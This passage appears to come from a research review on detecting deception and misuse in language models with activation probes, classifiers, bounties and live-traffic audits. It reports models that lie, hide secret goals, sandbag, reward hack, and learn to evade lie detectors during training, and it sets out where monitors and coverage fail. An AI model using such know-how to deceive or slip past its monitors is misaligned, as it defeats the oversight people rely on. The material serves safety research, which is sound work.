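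The researchers were suspicious that such a crude method worked so well. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. They found that whether a prompt would trigger the behaviour was one of the most prominent features of the model's activations, so many loosely related directions would pick it up. They suggest that inserting the backdoor may have created this signal, in which case a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. Smith and colleagues add that a model trained on a trigger may be responding by reflex. The experiment shows that a probe can detect when a planted backdoor will be triggered, which is much weaker evidence than showing that it can detect lying.

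### What the probe may be detecting instead

In the science pairs, every example labelled deceptive comes with an instruction to be dishonest, so a probe that separates the two sets may have learned to recognise the instruction. Its success is therefore not enough to show that the model internally represents its output as deceptive.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half in character and half as an ordinary assistant. Most earlier probes separated the false answers from the true ones fairly well. But every false answer followed a prompt to play a character, so the researchers then put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt.

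In another test, truth conflicts with following instructions. The model has to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for ranking true answers above false ones. Scores below 0.5 mean the probe tends to rate the false answer as more truthful.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against instructions |
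|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, science pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Anthropic, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Cooney and colleagues, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The middle column is open to interpretation. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. If the model takes on the flat-earther's beliefs, however, a probe with a low score could be working correctly. That argument doesn't apply to the last column, because the model isn't playing a character who believes that 7 + 6 is 11. The earlier probes seem to respond largely to whether the model is following instructions.

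The researchers' own probe avoids this because its training data include questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, with each answer labelled true or false. In those examples, the model assigned the wrong answer more than 99% of the probability shared between the two candidates, so response conflict would not have revealed the lie either. The researchers designed the training data to remove this problem, so the perfect score in the last column is unsurprising and the score of 0.976 is better evidence. But other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' probe passed all three confound tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when the true and false answers shared a character prompt.

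*AgentDecept* (2026) detected deception without using the deceiving model's own activations. It fed the text of a Gemini agent's runs through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsified information reached an AUROC of 0.979. Because the probe used GLM's representation of text that GLM had not written, the result cannot show that Gemini knew it was deceiving anyone. A company might still find such a probe useful, though it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false alarm rate and 56.8% at 2%.

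Sometimes there may be no deception to detect. Hopkins and colleagues used examples to teach models that an answer marked with a star was correct, then put the star on a wrong answer. The models chose it and justified the choice with arguments about the subject. This is labeled a "lie", but the part of the computation that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. People can also be wrong about why they made a decision without lying.

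Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models, instead of using probes, to answer whether a response was a lie. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie that appeared in training, but on new kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. Training on one form of feigned inability helped the detector catch another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. This is what one would expect if the detectors had learned to recognize particular settings.

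### Models with something to hide

A more demanding test uses models whose secrets the experimenters know. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models, each of which reasons about its secret before answering and denies it when asked. One has a hidden belief that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked the user's gender, it replies that it has no information about it.

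Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest responses it correctly passes. Random guessing scores 0.5. When models lied because a prompt told them to, the detectors' median scores on the corresponding base models were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models with trained secrets, an Apollo-style probe and a classifier based on token probabilities fell to about 0.5. The researchers' own probe, which reads the activations after asking "Did you lie?", scored 0.65.

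A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had used that same reasoning to confirm that each model held its secret belief. The test would therefore have excluded any model that kept its secret out of its written reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that their method is circular, since proving that a model is lying already requires a way to detect lies.

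Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) get much better results with a narrower target in *Telling FIBS*. Their probes target knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, and don't cover intent or statements that are true but misleading. They trained the probes on 163,016 conversations, half of them labelled honest. The label generally depends on whether the model contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation, so a reader can check it without having to work out what the model believes.

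Many of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" After a false answer, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is the truth. The reverse holds after a true answer, so a probe can't succeed just by reacting to conversations in which someone has lied. When monitoring a model, the system adds a similar question and compares the probe's scores for the two possible replies.

The probes worked well on agents that had secret orders to do something the user had not asked for. In one set of simulated workplaces, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The gap was much larger at a 1% false alarm rate. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built from Kimi K3, a large open model.

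These comparisons need some caution because the text monitors could not see the agent's standing instructions, while the activations reflect everything the agent had read, including the secret orders. The probe can't have relied on the orders alone, because steps that came before the agent acted on them counted as harmless. But an agent with a bad goal of its own would have no such orders in its prompt. The false alarm rate is also per step, so if errors were independent, a 1% rate would interrupt about 40% of honest 50-step runs. In one of the two test environments, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to keep false alarms down, and an operator won't always know what to ask about.

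If two models deny having the same hidden goal and only one is lying, a monitor that reads just the denials can't tell which. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. On five of the eight, the probes separated true from false denials with an AUROC above 0.90. Some of the improvement over the earlier study may come from using AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold that carries over from training to the new model.

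This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the secret, but it is less clear that a probe is the best way to extract it. The researchers also compared the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial as its next reply. This simple measure did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908.

Two of the models also show how hard it can be to tell what a model believes. One promotes a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaves normally with everyone else. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-user persona may believe it has no hidden goal. On another model, which secretly does badly at maths, the AUROC was only 0.63. They argue that this model was also unaware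 of its habit, and the AUROC did rise to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may well be right, but if any missed lie can be explained as a sincere belief, it is hard to say what would count as the probe failing.

### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by cheating, is easier to study because models do it often and researchers can inspect the work. An agent might find the answer key or exploit a bug in the grading program. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark.

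At these rates, a much smaller share of alarms are false than in the previous section. If half of all runs involve cheating, a monitor that catches 90% of them with a 5% false alarm rate is right in about 95% of its alarms. But Goodfire's description of reward hacking is broad. It includes copying a solution from memory when told not to, and reasoning about hidden tests, both of which may make a benchmark result unreliable without deceiving anyone.

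To find the signal, Goodfire's researchers wrote simple synthetic examples of two kinds of code, averaged the activations for each kind and subtracted one average from the other, much as Anthropic had done with its yes-or-no question. They report that the resulting probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cheating that language models miss when they read an agent's written reasoning. If this holds in ordinary use, the probes would be very useful, because agents produce far too much text for people to review.

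The claim that models "know" they are cheating rests partly on another test, in which the researchers searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated the signal most strongly. One passage was about computer manufacturers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. This shows that the signal is related to cheating and is not an accident of the code examples. But a model processing those passages is not cheating, so the signal responds to cheating as a topic, and an agent that honestly reports a flaw in a grading program might set it off too.

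Interpreting a signal by its most striking examples has misled researchers before. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla, 2025) tested features that an automated process had labelled as deception-related. These features rarely activated when models lied strategically in a game, and changing more than 100 of them did not stop the lying. Unlabelled activations still separated deceptive responses from compliant ones in an insider-trading test. The findings are preliminary, but they suggest that a feature's label is poor evidence of what it does.

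Changing the activations is a better test of whether a signal contributes to the behaviour. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor from an early version of a coding model, without any examples of cheating by models. After further training made cheating more common, the unchanged monitor detected it in the later version. Steering the model with the same representation reduced cheating while preserving answers that succeeded honestly. The evidence for deception is less encouraging. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that a direction useful for detecting deception may not control it. Even successful steering shows only that the model uses the information, not that it is aware of it.

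### Before, during or after the lie

A monitor meant to stop a response needs evidence early in that response, but few of the probes in these studies provide it. The table shows when each probe reads the activations.

| Probe | When it reads | Prediction or recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, sleeper agents | Last token of the prompt | Prediction before any output |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Tokens of the response | Recognition during or after it |
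| Von Klinski and colleagues | End of the response | Recognition afterwards |
| Cooney and colleagues | Reply to "Did you lie?" | Recognition afterwards |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, agents | After each step | Recognition afterwards |

The only clear prediction of misbehaviour in the table depends on a trigger already in the prompt. A probe that scores response tokens could in principle raise an alarm before a false statement is complete, but these probes average their scores over the response, so the results don't show how early the alarm would come.

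Goodfire describes a signal that accompanies reward hacking and proposes pausing runs to stop hacks in progress. Qu's monitor also locates the cheating within a response. It shows the model moving from solving the problem to reasoning about an exploit and then carrying it out, so an alarm at the middle stage would come before the exploit itself. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* scores every token and finds that the signal often appears early and persists, though the timing differs between models. These models had been fine-tuned in ways that led to reward hacking, so an early signal may partly reflect that training, much as the signal in the sleeper agents may reflect their planted switch.

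*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses probes to look for earlier signs, during training, that a model is learning to cheat. The probes read the model's activations at the last token of a prompt that asks it to assess a finished solution. They track whether the model recognizes that the solution is wrong and whether it predicts that a flawed grader will accept it anyway. The solutions stay the same throughout training, so any change in the activations must come from changes in the model. The probes could warn a developer that a model is becoming able to exploit its grader, but they don't predict whether the model will cheat in a particular response.

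A probe can still detect a secret task early enough to stop the agent. In one run that Hollinsworth and colleagues plot, the probe's score crosses the threshold at the first step of the secret task. If that step only opens a file, an alarm leaves time to stop the agent before it sends the contents anywhere.

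## Testing monitors under attack and in live use

Most of the results so far come from examples that researchers collected or wrote. In live use, a monitor faces unselected traffic, some of it from people who want the monitor to fail. Developers therefore test a monitor on data held back from training, then on a different kind of data, then against people paid to defeat it. After that, they can run it silently on live traffic and search for harm it didn't flag. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee that a monitor will pass the next.

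### Held-out and shifted data

Held-out data are examples that a developer collects along with the training data but doesn't train on. A monitor that does well on them has learned something more general than its training examples. But the held-out examples share the training data's quirks, so a good score is only weak evidence of how the monitor will perform on traffic from other sources.

Held-out data also become a less reliable test with reuse. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a probe, each of which really catches 90% of attacks, and tests them all on the same 200 held-out attacks. Chance typically moves a score by about two percentage points, so if the versions' errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would catch about 95%. To avoid this bias, developers usually split the data into three parts. They train on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose a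 version and a threshold, and report results on the third (the test set).

Kramár and colleagues used a harder test, in which every test set differs in kind from the training and validation data, and no prompt appears in more than one set. Of the nine error rates they measured, four concern kinds of prompt that the probes never saw in training: long harmless prompts, long attacks, existing jailbreaks and attacks from an automated system. Testing on shifted data like this revealed that some probes missed nearly all attacks in long prompts, a failure that testing only on held-out short prompts would have hidden.

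But a developer can only test the shifts it thinks of. Recorded attacks also don't change in response to the monitor. Old jailbreaks were written to beat earlier systems, and a real attacker who gets a refusal tries something else.

### Paying people to defeat the monitor

In red-teaming, people attack a system on its owner's behalf, often for a reward called a bounty. Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. Language models wrote grading criteria for each question and scored the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. An attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

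The table gives the results for the four systems whose costs appeared in the previous section on thresholds.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

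Participants spent 1,736 hours testing the cascade that included the probe. None found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

The cascade with the probe has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. If this cascade were as easy to beat as the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would be about 12%. If it were as robust as the cascade of two text classifiers, that chance would be about 48%. So the test is moderate evidence of an improvement on the oldest system and almost no evidence that the probe made the cascade harder to beat.

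The result is better evidence that the probe did not greatly increase the rate of vulnerabilities. If the system with the probe had three times the text-only cascade's rate, the chance of finding at most one vulnerability would be only about 3%. This matters because the probe was added mainly to save computation. All these calculations treat attempts as independent, but an attacker usually sends many variations on one idea, so the real uncertainty is larger.

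The case for reading the prompt and response together is stronger, because all three newer systems do this and had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate.

Cunningham and colleagues also found four vulnerabilities in the oldest system that worked on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours finding them. The single exchange classifier had one such vulnerability, which took 100 hours to find. The average for the cascade of text classifiers was 33 hours, but this covers all five high-risk vulnerabilities.

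The cascade with the probe had the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. That comparison favours a system with only one vulnerability, because the shortest of 13 search times will usually be shorter than a single search time, even if every vulnerability was equally hard to find.

### How effort and rules change the result

A discovery rate depends on the attackers as well as the monitor. On the cascade with the probe, participants averaged one attempt every 32 seconds, so many attempts may have been scripted or small variations on earlier ones. If a script had made ten times as many attempts without finding anything new, the rate per attempt would have fallen by 90%, but the monitor would have been no safer. Measuring discoveries per hour avoids this problem, but that rate still depends on the attackers' skill.

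A bounty's rules also affect its results. If it pays only for strategies that work on all eight questions, participants have little reason to pursue one that reliably works on four, even though a real attacker might need only one answer. An attack that gets perfect answers to five questions doesn't count as high-risk under the definition above. Cunningham and colleagues changed both the bounty structure and the questions before testing the cascade of text classifiers, so the cascade's rate and the single exchange classifier's rate may match by coincidence.

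A test's result can also depend on how skilled the attackers are. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the model behind the text-only cascade answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would. But experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic acknowledged this limit in a goal set in February 2026 and archived in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, saying it might have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate. It aimed to build an internal method, probably automated, that found jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bounty programme combined. It then compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October.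 Anthropic set this standard and judged the result itself. But if one automated system can match hundreds of participants, a bounty that ends without a success is weak evidence that a monitor would stop an attacker with similar tools.

A successful attack may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A test that counts every answer as a success therefore exaggerates the danger. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage to the model's abilities.

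Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. They cite other researchers who argue that preventing such attacks is extremely difficult and may be impossible. Their study covers only prompts about cyberattacks, but the problem does not seem specific to that subject.

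This is compatible with Anthropic's results because the two companies measured different things. In Anthropic's tests, attackers rarely found one strategy that worked on most of eight questions. An adaptive attack on a single request has an easier goal, and its success rate measures only whether the attacker eventually gets through. A monitor can make attacks slower and more expensive even if persistent attackers usually succeed.

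The extra work also gives the operator more chances to notice the attack. If an attacker needs 1,000 attempts and the monitor flags 900 of them, an operator that tracks flags by account can close the account long before the attack succeeds. Kramár and colleagues suggest combining their probes with user-level defences. Tracking flags by account helps less against an attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts or perfects the method on a copy of the system.

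### A silent run on live traffic

Red-teamers send mostly attacks, so their attempts provide little evidence about false alarms. A shadow deployment, in which the monitor runs on live traffic without blocking anything, measures how often it would interrupt real users. Cunningham and colleagues measured a 0.05% refusal rate this way. A shadow deployment also tests whether the monitor can keep up with heavy traffic.

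Silent runs are especially useful for mid-generation monitors because the model finishes its response even after an alarm. When a live monitor halts a response, a reviewer has to judge the alarm from a fragment, without knowing how the response would have ended. In a silent run, the detective-novel monitor might raise an alarm at the sentence about the twist. If the chatbot then discusses the author's prose without naming anyone, the reviewer knows that the alarm was false. If the chatbot names the murderer, the reviewer can count how many tokens earlier the alarm came.

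A company can also compare two monitors by reviewing only the exchanges on which they disagree. Suppose both run silently on the same million exchanges. Monitor A flags 60 that B passes, and B flags 200 that A passes. Reviewers read these 260 exchanges and find 30 harmful ones in each group. The two monitors therefore catch the same number of harmful exchanges, but B raises 140 more false alarms.

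However, the comparison leaves out the harmful exchanges that both monitors missed, so a silent run can't measure the detection rate. It also can't show how people will react. Attackers have no reason to adapt to a monitor that never stops them. Ordinary users may rephrase a question after the monitor cuts off the answer, and so set off a second alarm, but this happens only in live use. If an older monitor is already halting responses, the new one can't be tested on how those responses would have continued.

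Real traffic is especially valuable for testing monitors that look for misconduct by the model itself, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test gives the monitor nothing to detect during that test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses models' awareness of being tested as a problem for fixed tests, and describes simulated deployment as another way to study their behaviour.

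### Searching the traffic that the monitor passed

To find out what a monitor misses, someone has to examine exchanges it did not flag. The simplest method is to review a random sample. Suppose an agent takes a million steps and the monitor flags 10,000 of them, including 900 that are really unauthorised. Reviewers then check 1% of the other 990,000 steps and find 3 more unauthorised ones. The estimate for all the unflagged steps is

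missed steps ≈ 3 / 0.01 = 300

and the estimated detection rate is 900 / (900 + 300), or 75%. Because it depends on just three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 94%.

Random samples work much less well when harm is very rare. In the earlier example, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges in a million. A 1% sample of the rest has only about a 5% chance of containing any of the five it missed. If reviewers check 10,000 exchanges and find no harm, the monitor could still have missed up to about 300 harmful exchanges per million. It would then have caught only 95 of 395, or 24%. Random audits can reveal a common failure, but they can't confirm that a monitor catches nearly every request for help with a weapon.

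An auditor is more likely to find problems by searching where they are more common. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had contributed. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

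In one of these conversations, a user asked for a spreadsheet program that would delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. A mid-generation monitor would have had little evidence of the mistake, because the request was ambiguous and the problem became clear only when the user ran the program and complained. But the search method depends on the user being unhappy, and someone who gets instructions for a weapon is likely to be pleased. Sheahan describes one possible scam that the search caught partly by luck, because the user's messages asking another person for money sounded distressed.

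### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's internal agents that includes random sampling. Activation probes first flag activity, then a language-model reviewer checks what they flagged and a random sample of what they didn't. Suspicious cases can then go to an investigative agent, to a further automated investigation and finally to people who decide how to respond.

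The random sample lets the later stages catch some of what the probes miss and gives OpenAI a running estimate of the amount missed, although the estimate excludes anything the reviewer also fails to recognise. Sampling also makes long-running misbehaviour harder to hide. If the sample were 1% of unflagged steps, an agent that took 100 unauthorised steps without triggering the probes would have about a 63% chance of having at least one reviewed.

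OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the monitors. Sampling only helps with activity that reaches the system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a study by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, found gaps in the system's coverage as it stood in July.

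### A second assessment after each response

Anthropic looks for missed misuse by having Claude assess its own conversations. The system, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's responses to prompt the assessment. The assessment covers whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the case, along with a one-sentence reason.

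The assessment comes too late to stop the response, but it uses little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%. This makes it practical to assess every conversation instead of a small sample.

At a 1% false alarm rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of those it rated high-priority. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that neither flags doesn't count as a miss. 凤凰网 notes that Claude learned to make these assessments from examples written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have inherited its blind spots.

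Some evidence suggests that the method generalises beyond its training examples. When Anthropic removed all fraud examples from the training data, self-assessment still caught at least 80% of fraud cases, according to 凤凰网. The method also works much better in more capable models. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false alarm rate.

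A 1% false alarm rate would be far too high for a monitor that halts responses. It is more tolerable here because Anthropic groups the flags by customer and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team. If errors were independent, an ordinary account with 50 exchanges a day would have about a 39% chance of at least one false flag that day, but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. At a 78% detection rate, an account with ten harmful exchanges would almost certainly get at least three flags. But false alarms will cluster on people such as chemists, whose harmless requests resemble one another, so someone still has to read the cases.

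Self-assessment did poorly when Anthropic tested it as a live defence, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which messages the system blocked and keep revising them. Attackers get no such feedback when the assessment stays hidden, which is a good argument for keeping at least one monitor that never visibly intervenes.

Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. 凤凰网 reports that in one case it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. These cases show that the other safeguards had important gaps, but they can't be used to calculate those safeguards' detection rate, because nobody knows how much misuse self-assessment also missed.

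### A checklist for a developer's claim

A developer may claim that its monitor works on the basis of any of these tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. The following questions help to judge one:

- What counted as harmful, and who or what decided? If another classifier supplied the labels, the result measures agreement with that classifier.
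- What were the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same threshold?
- How did the test examples differ from the training examples, and did the developer choose the threshold or the final version using the test set?
- Could the attackers adapt? The developer should give the number of successes, the hours spent, the attackers' skills and what the bounty paid for, as well as a rate.
- How much harmful text or how many actions got out before the alarm took effect?
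- Which traffic does the monitor cover? Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A detection rate from a test doesn't apply to traffic that the monitor never sees.
- How does the developer look for misses, and how many could its audits have overlooked?
- Does the result belong to the monitor or to all the safeguards together? OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists model training, isolated test environments and blocking alongside monitoring, and an attack may fail because of any of them.
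- Has anyone outside the company checked the current version? OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

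## Whether a model could learn to evade its monitor

A monitor that passes every test can still fail later, because developers keep training the model it monitors. After more training, the model may produce the same harmful output without triggering the monitor. This failure comes from a change in the model itself, whereas attacks by users exploit weaknesses the monitor already has.

A model could learn to evade its monitor in three ways. Developers might reward it for getting low scores from the monitor, and training on a monitor's scores has led to honesty in some cases and evasion in others. Training for some other purpose might change the activations that a probe reads, and there is good evidence that this can accidentally stop the probe from working. A model that knows it is being watched might also deliberately control its activations, but the evidence for this is weak.

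### What a penalty on flagged harm rewards

Suppose a developer adds a lie detector to training. Every answer earns 1 point, but the developer deducts 2 points from any answer that contains a lie and sets off the detector. The middle column shows the resulting rewards. The last column shows the rewards that *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used to represent users who prefer a pleasant lie as long as nobody exposes it.

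| Answer | Penalty for flagged lies | Users prefer undetected lies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 |
| Lie that the detector flags | −1 | −1 |
| Lie that the detector misses | 1 | 2 |

In the middle column, the penalty applies only to lies that the detector flags, so an honest answer and an undetected lie earn the same reward. Which one the model learns depends on which is easier to learn from where it starts. If the developer also penalises honest answers that the detector flags by mistake, an undetected lie earns slightly more than honesty. When 1% of honest answers are flagged, honesty earns 0.98 points on average and an undetected lie still earns 1.

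A sensitive detector makes evasion harder to learn. If a model lies in 2% of its answers and the detector catches 95% of the lies, only one answer in 1,000 is an undetected lie, so training has few of them to reinforce. If the detector catches half of the lies, one answer in 100 is an undetected lie.

In the last column, undetected lies pay better than honesty. If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, the average lie earns

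2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*

Lying earns less on average than the 1 point for honesty once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But the detection rate can fall during training, because training reinforces whichever lies earn the most and so changes the mixture of lies the model tells.

### When training with a lie detector ended in honesty

Cundy and Gleave tested this with about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks a company's chatbot about recent problems, and the chatbot's instructions mention that the app has shown unsuitable content to children. The researchers trained a lie-detecting probe on 5% of the examples, used it to help label the rest, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on those labels.

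They compared two training methods. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the rewards they get. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows three of the resulting models.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
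| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, the models' behavior changed sharply when the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%, far above the one-third in the simple calculation. They then lied in more than 85% of their answers and usually escaped the detector. Learning from fixed pairs was safer, probably because the model could not try out answers and see which ones earned a high reward.

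A penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. This fits the incentive argument, because the penalty makes honesty the easier option even when an undetected lie would get a higher reward.

Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activations throughout, so their study does not show whether a model can learn to hide deception in its own activations. They also simulated the human labellers. They expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn evasion, but detectors also tend to improve with model size, so the threshold for a current model is hard to estimate.

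### Training directly on a probe's score

In the earliest of these studies, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a probe to penalise signs of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They applied the probe to a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training. The penalty made several open models less sycophantic.

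In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also kept the reward probes separate from the model being trained. They rewarded Gemma-3-12B for correcting or retracting false claims, using probes that read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could not raise its reward by changing its own activations. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims. The rest came from corrections and retractions prompted by a separate set of monitoring probes, so the 58% figure is weak evidence of what training on probe scores does by itself.

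In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B using probes on the model itself, then checked whether toxicity was still detectable. They had the model respond to toxic online comments. In one experiment, they used a probe or a text classifier to choose better and worse answers, then trained the model on these fixed pairs. In the other, they trained the model on toxic comments, with or without a penalty based on the probe's score.

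After training, the researchers tested two more kinds of probe. Held-out probes were made before the training but were not used in it, and retrained probes were trained on the new model's activations.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
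| Pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |

The untrained model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of the prompts, so every version trained on pairs improved. The penalty only slightly reduced the harm from training on toxic comments.

Toxicity stayed detectable after training on probe scores. Even the probe that supplied the penalty kept an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mostly lowered all the scores without changing their order. AUROC depends only on the order, so it would hardly change, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would start to miss toxic responses, and an operator would have to reset the threshold.

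Surprisingly, probes did worst after training that used the text classifier and no probes. But the evidence is weak, because Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once, on a small model, and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. The difference between 11% and 14% is therefore three responses.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) looks at a stronger form of training, in which the probe's score was the only signal for better behaviour. It compares fixed probes with probes that the researchers updated as the model changed. With fixed probes, the models learned to get good scores while remaining harmful.

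Updating the probes during training improved the model's actual behaviour. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the honesty score of Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of them. Its general abilities barely changed. Probes trained from scratch afterwards still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before. The incentive argument explains why updating helps. A probe that keeps adapting to the model is harder to evade, so it becomes easier for the model to get a good score by changing its behaviour.

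The results for harmful requests were more mixed. The researchers used two models that did not refuse such requests, one of which had been deliberately edited to stop refusing. After training with updated probes, the models gave much less harmful help but explicitly refused at most 1% of the requests. A probe can penalise harm without specifying what a good answer would be. One model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other responses were broken text.

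### Updates that blind a probe by accident

A model's activations can also change when nobody is training against the monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Some updates were quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so it needs fewer resources to run. The others were light fine-tuning, for example to improve how the model followed instructions or handled personal data.

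| Update | Probes that lost at least 0.05 AUROC | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

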